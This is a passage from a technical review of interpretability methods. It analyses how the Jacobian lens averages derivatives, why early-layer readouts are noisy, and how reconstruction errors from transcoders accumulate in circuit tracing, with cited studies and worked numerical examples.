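- ρ_c(v) measures consistency across contexts. It is the length of the response averaged over both positions and contexts, divided by the mean length from the previous step.

Both consistency measures lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the three quantities cancels the denominators and leaves the length of J·v, so

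largest singular value of J = largest value of a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v) over all directions v

The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it shows that growth alone does not make a direction prominent in the average. A direction that grows 100-fold with a combined consistency of 0.05 has a weight of 5, less than the weight of 8 for one that grows tenfold with a combined consistency of 0.8.

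In the extreme case, a strong response disappears completely. Adapting an example from Ostrow and colleagues, suppose that the Jacobians in two contexts are

(u, v) → (2·u, 10·v) and (u, v) → (2·u, −10·v)

Their average is (u, v) → (2·u, 0). One context multiplies v by 10 and the other by −10, so ρ_c is 0 for v and v drops out of the average. For the activation (1, 5), the two Jacobians give (2, 50) and (2, −50), while the average gives (2, 0). The lens would show only u, which makes up 4% of the activation's squared length and has a much smaller effect than v in both contexts.

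A language model might reverse a response like this when the context changes what a word implies. Ostrow and colleagues' example is a text that begins with "today is opposite day". The lens can also select directions with little variance. In Sonnet 4.5, the active lens vectors accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by hidden states that move around rings. The faster a state turns, the more its effects on successive tokens cancel. According to their formula, if 80% of the information about a state survives each step, a state that makes a quarter turn per token has 16% of the weight of a stationary one. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The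 results matched the theory less closely when they varied consistency across contexts.

They did not measure the three quantities in large language models. They did compare average and individual Jacobians from four such models, on 96 texts that included news, poems, recipes, contracts and computer code, and found that both the singular values and the leading singular directions differed. They present the differences in directions as two-dimensional plots of the distances between matrices, which do not show how much a readout would change.

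### The average slope and the best-fitting line

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as a least-squares fit instead. Let f be the function from a middle-layer activation h to the average of the model's last-layer activations at the same and later positions. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

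The right-hand side is the slope of the linear map that best predicts f(h) over the whole distribution. So when h is Gaussian, averaging the derivatives of f gives the same matrix as fitting a linear regression, however nonlinear f is. The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average derivative into a correlation between f(h) and the gradient of the log density, which is linear in h for a Gaussian.

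Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The scalar function f(h) = tanh(5h), which is close to a step from −1 to 1, shows how much the distribution can matter.

| Distribution of h | Average slope | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
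| Two tight clusters, at −1 and 1 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

The two distributions have the same mean and variance. In the second, all the inputs lie on plateaus of the curve, so the average slope does not reflect the step between the plateaus. If real activations lie on plateaus, the lens could differ greatly from the best linear fit for the same reason.

The regression and the Jacobian would still differ even with Gaussian activations, because a Jacobian holds the activations at earlier positions fixed and a regression does not. The regression therefore also captures the effects of anything correlated with h. Suppose the output is h + 2z, where z comes from an earlier position, both variables have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but the best-fitting slope on h alone is 1 + 2·0.8 = 2.6. This may partly explain why the tuned lens jumps ahead to the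 answer, since it can use anything in the activation that correlates with the answer, whether or not the later layers use it.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with least squares is only approximate. In Qwen3-8B, they estimated one error from the nonlinearity of f and another from the non-Gaussian distribution, and both were smaller in layers closer to the output. They suggest that these errors explain why the lens fails in early layers. Their estimate of the total error is harder to interpret because it adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between two matrices, and these quantities have different units.

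### Why early layers are hard to read

Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. They leave open whether the lens fails there or those layers do not yet contain concepts the model could put into words.

Growth is an obvious possible cause of distortion here, as it was in attribution patching. Yan and colleagues found that the squared size of the Jacobian is largest for early layers and falls towards the output. But growth can distort a readout only if it is uneven across directions. The early lens does look uneven, because its vectors lie in a small part of the activation space and are nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens. Fernando and Guitchounts found that a few directions account for most of the stretch, which also suggests uneven growth.

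Yet the averaging could produce the same pattern without any growth. Skifstad and colleagues found that the Jacobians of a single layer differ between inputs, and such differences can compound across layers. Suppose that every layer preserves the length of every perturbation in every context. Suppose also that, at each layer, 99% of the response along one direction and 95% along another is common to all contexts, and the rest points in unrelated directions. After 20 layers, the average retains 82% of the first response and 36% of the second. After 60 layers, it retains 55% and 5%. The first response is then about 12 times as large as the second in the average, although neither has grown.

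Two measurements also count against growth as the main cause. Gurnee and colleagues compared how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to lens vectors and to random directions. The responses were about equal in the first third of the layers, but in the middle layers, where the readouts are clear, the block responded up to ten times as strongly to lens vectors. But they fed the block each direction on its own, so the responses in real activations may differ.

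In the other measurement, Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. They counted the places (combinations of layer and position) where an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. Keeping the top 20% of pairs raised the average count from 18.7 to 22.1, although it should have fallen if strong growth were what makes readouts noisy. Keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. These counts cover all layers, so they are only indirect evidence about the early ones.

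Errors in the derivatives themselves are a better explanation. In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) replaced some derivatives with the propagation rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had used to improve attribution patching. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens uses the same forward pass as the Jacobian lens and changes only the factors in the backward pass. The activations are therefore identical, so any improvement must come from a better map.

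The improvement was often large. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, and the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did, which suggests that the early readouts are not just word associations. At least some of the noise in early readouts therefore comes from the lens.

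Blank and colleagues found no advantage for the R-lens in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model they tested (in a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the feed-forward blocks). *U-Space* (2026) uses lenses to detect a model's uncertainty and reports that the R-lens did not improve detection in early layers. The comparison also does not separate errors in the derivatives from growth, because one of the rules halves the response of each feed-forward block relative to the skip connection, which reduces the growth the block causes as well as correcting for its nonlinearity.

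Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows the kind of nonlinearity that a Jacobian from an early layer to the output would have to approximate. They replaced the input vector of a country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, varied the proportions, and recorded where the resulting activation lay between those of the two pure inputs. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country's activation over a range of proportions, then switched sharply to the other's.

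They take this as evidence that the layer where readouts become clear marks a change in the model, not just in the lens. One would also expect this from the gradual sharpening of activation plateaus. A Jacobian that starts before the switch has formed can miss it, as in the example with two clusters, while one that starts later has fewer such steps ahead of it.

In some models, a few unusual positions may also distort the average. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a report by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens predicted the model's own next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. This contradicts the earlier work less than the title suggests, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. But leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank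 of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The network's depth was the same in both cases, so depth alone cannot explain most of that error. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens made no meaningful difference, so the causes of early noise may differ between models.

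## Circuit tracing, where approximation errors pass from layer to layer

Researchers use circuit tracing to describe how a model reaches its answer to a prompt as a series of steps that a person can follow. The method approximates part of every layer, so errors from one layer enter the next. The Jacobian lens makes only one approximation, which is to replace all the later layers with a single matrix.

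### Replacing a block with a sum of features

Individual neurons make poor steps in such a description, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use the latents of sparse autoencoders instead, which people who trace circuits usually call features. A transcoder also produces a sum of a few active features, but it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding an activation. It reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output as

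a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + a₃·d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and aᵢ is the strength of its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token.

A transcoder's prediction of a block's output is never exact. When the transcoder replaces the block in a running model, its error enters the residual stream and perturbs every later layer. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream causes the same problem, and it must reconstruct the whole vector, including the part that the skip connection would have carried forward exactly.

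### A new error at every layer

Suppose every layer multiplies the error it receives by g and adds a new error of size ε:

next error = g · (error so far) + ε

If the error starts at zero, the total after L layers is ε·(1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1)), the same sum as for the remainder in the scalar model. The table gives the totals for 32 layers.

| g | Total if all errors share a direction | Total if their directions are unrelated | Layers that cause half of the first total |
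|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10ε | 2.3ε | the last 7 |
| 1 | 32ε | 5.7ε | any 16 |
| 1.2 | 1,700ε | 515ε | the first 4 |

With g = 1, errors neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers, so the total of 32ε is just the sum of the new errors added at each layer. If errors grow by 20% per layer, the total is 53 times as large, and if they shrink by 10% per layer, it falls to less than a third of 32ε.

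The blocks' true outputs also accumulate in the residual stream, so the error can grow without becoming a larger share of the stream. Suppose each error is a third as long as the block's output and g is 1. If the errors and outputs all point in unrelated directions, the total error after 16 layers is still a third as long as the combined outputs. If the errors share a direction and the outputs do not, the total error is 1.3 times as long as the combined outputs.

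### The replacement model and its corrected version

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and every later one. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error is 21.7%. If these errors are fractions of the outputs' squared length, as is usual, the error vectors are about 34% and 47% as long as the outputs.

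Errors of this size are common. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the errors at every layer are less than 30% as long as the outputs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and a small Llama model explain 70% to 80% of the variance, so their errors are about half as long as the variation they have to reproduce. For vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports typical values of 89% to 95%, which correspond to errors 22% to 33% as long as that variation.

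Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's output in place of each feed-forward block's output and runs attention as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

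To study a single prompt, circuit tracing corrects the replacement model in two ways. It adds the transcoder's exact error at each block to that block's output as a constant, and it holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their original values. On that prompt, every activation and output then matches the original model exactly. The constant cancels each error before it reaches the next layer, so ε is zero in the recursion and the value of g does not matter.

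The second correction makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. For a feature that writes to only one layer, it is

effect of feature s on feature t = a_s · (d_sᵀ · J · r_t)

where r_t is the direction that feature t reads. J contains every path from s to t through skip connections and fixed attention patterns, but none through feed-forward blocks, because the features stand in for those. A cross-layer feature needs one such term for each layer it writes to. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold below which a feature stays at zero. An attribution graph shows the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, with arrows for these linear effects.

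Haiku's graph for "36+59=" contains one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

### How well the corrected model predicts the effects of perturbations

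Two models that match exactly on one prompt may still respond differently to a perturbation, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in both models, at a single token position, and compared its effects at each later layer. They perturbed along random directions, along directions that features read, and by changing the strength of an earlier feature. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

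One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies a squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all of this error came from the direction. Over more layers, the error in direction grew gradually, but the error in length became very large, especially with the larger transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization causes the errors in length. As in attribution patching, the denominator no longer grows when a perturbation lengthens the residual stream, so it no longer limits the perturbation's effect. If this raised the growth factor from 1 to 1.1 per layer, the corrected model would overestimate the effect 4.6-fold after 16 layers, even if it predicted the direction perfectly.

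Errors in direction may arise because transcoders are trained to match a block's output, while the response to a small perturbation depends on the derivatives. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders and feed-forward blocks in Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobians agreed mostly on features that nearly copy a single neuron. The other features matched the block's Jacobian poorly and varied more between training runs.

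Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. This result is more encouraging, but a rank correlation doesn't detect errors in the overall size of the predictions. Direct effects are also almost certain to agree with the graph, because the experiment holds the attention patterns fixed and sends the feature's output along the same linear paths. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the graph predicts indirect effects, which pass through other features.

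### What the fixed attention and the error terms hide

These tests held attention fixed in the original model too, so they cannot detect errors that come from changes in where the model attends. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it found that 1945 was the correct answer.

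The error terms keep the activations exact but explain nothing, because no arrows lead into them. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to its source.

Two scores measure the gaps that approximation errors leave in a traced circuit. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the input tokens. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

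The large gap in the second score probably comes from the number of steps. If a share c of the influence survives each step, a share c^n survives n steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. The formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the measured scores. Errors added at each step can therefore undermine long explanations even if no layer amplifies them.

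Cross-layer features shorten the paths partly by hiding amplification across layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, so later layers have to amplify information to keep it readable. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from ordinary transcoders contains a chain of seven steps made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but leaves out amplification that happens in the model.

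Similar outputs also do not guarantee similar mechanisms. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small that reached 59% token accuracy. The test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire found features that promote large numbers, but the most influential one favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Other features responded only to a narrow range of years or a single year.

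The choice of transcoder can change a result completely. To test an earlier finding that language models plan the rhymes in a poem, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses features to steer open models towards a different word. The strength of the effect varied with the transcoder rather than the model. The intended word reached a probability of 0.48 to 0.85 with transcoders from one source, but never exceeded 0.000005 with transcoders from another.

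### Do reconstruction errors do more damage than noise?

The size of ε alone does not determine how much it changes the model's output, because later layers respond much more strongly to errors in some directions than in others. In 2024, Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, with either a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the probabilities, so the reconstructions changed the probabilities roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times as much.

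Gurnee called the errors pathological and considered whether they did more damage than random noise because they reinforced each other across tokens. But the gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token. It was smaller, and sometimes reversed, for the outputs of attention steps. A reader repeated part of the test with noise matched to the reconstruction by angle instead of distance. At GPT-2's first attention step, which is unusually sensitive to noise, the random noise did far more damage than the reconstruction.

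Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the main result but questioned the comparison with Gurnee's noise, which was equally strong in all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They generated artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the noise. These perturbations usually changed the output about as much as reconstruction errors of the same length. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, though the match varied between layers.

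So the errors do more damage than plain random noise, but they are not unusually harmful for perturbations in directions that the model uses. A growth factor measured with random noise would underestimate g for reconstruction errors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* gives another reason not to call the errors pathological. Its experiments moved an activation step by step towards a target activation. The output changed fastest at step 41.1 on average for real targets, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random targets.

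The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. If errors at different layers depend on the activation in much the same way, they could point in similar directions and add up faster than unrelated errors.

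A larger reconstruction error can change a model's predictions less than a smaller one does. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward block and corrected their combined output with a trained matrix. This method had a much larger reconstruction error than transcoders but stayed closer to the original model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim report a similar result for autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations.

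### Replacing all the layers at once

The most informative measurements come from a model with only four layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the model's feed-forward blocks in three ways, all meant to preserve the model's output. They measured how much the prediction loss rose when the transcoders replaced the blocks.

| Training | One block replaced | All four replaced, each reading the original stream | All four replaced, each reading the altered stream |
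|---|---|---|---|
| One block at a time | 0.13–0.19 | – | 0.56–0.99 |
| All four, original stream | – | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| All four, altered stream | – | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |

These are large losses. In the same model, an increase of 0.31 is equivalent to stopping training after 8% of the computation.

In the first row, the loss increases from four separate replacements would total 0.52 to 0.76, while making all four at once raises the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. If the ends of the ranges correspond, the combined increase is only 8% to 30% above the sum. For small errors, the loss increase is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so four equal errors in unrelated directions should raise the loss four times as much as one. If they shared a direction, they should raise it 16 times as much, or by 2.1 to 3.0. The measured increase is much closer to what unrelated errors would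 produce.

This comparison still includes some amplification, because later layers act on the error from replacing a single block before its effect on performance is measured. Separate figures for each layer would help, since errors from early layers should hurt performance more if amplification is strong, but Bushnaq and colleagues report only the average.

The second row shows a different kind of amplification. The transcoders worked well when they read the original stream, but loss increased roughly ten times as much when they read a stream containing each other's errors. They had learned to preserve the final output together, without each having to imitate its own block, so their responses to unfamiliar inputs could make small errors much worse. In the third row, the transcoders had trained on the altered stream and learned to compensate for earlier errors, but they failed when those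 errors were missing.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method splits the model's weight matrices into simple parts and uses only those that matter for a given input. It increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tests. They attribute this stability to training with many random and deliberately harmful combinations of removed parts, and to keeping the model's original nonlinear functions.

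Results from larger models depend heavily on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original model in 98.7% of cases on the study's own prompts, compared with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues found on tokens chosen to be uncertain. Tests of single blocks can also mislead. *DifFRACT* (2026) notes that small errors in each block of an image generator could compound into a substantial drift in the finished image, so it tests all 32 replacements together, without error terms.

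The 50% match for the 18-layer model is evidence against strong amplification. If all 17 replaced blocks have outputs of equal length, and each adds an error 34% as long in an unrelated direction, then without amplification the total error is 34% as long as the combined outputs. If errors grew by 20% per layer relative to the outputs, the total error would be almost three times as long as the combined outputs. A model with that much error would be unlikely to choose the same token as the original model half the time when the next token is uncertain.

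When transcoders that imitate individual blocks replace a whole model, most of the loss therefore probably comes from new errors at every layer. Amplification matters more when the transcoders have learned to rely on each other, and when the corrected model is used to predict how large a perturbation's effect will be many layers later. The evidence for this is still limited, because the clearest comparison comes from four layers and no one has measured g directly by following a single reconstruction error through a large model.
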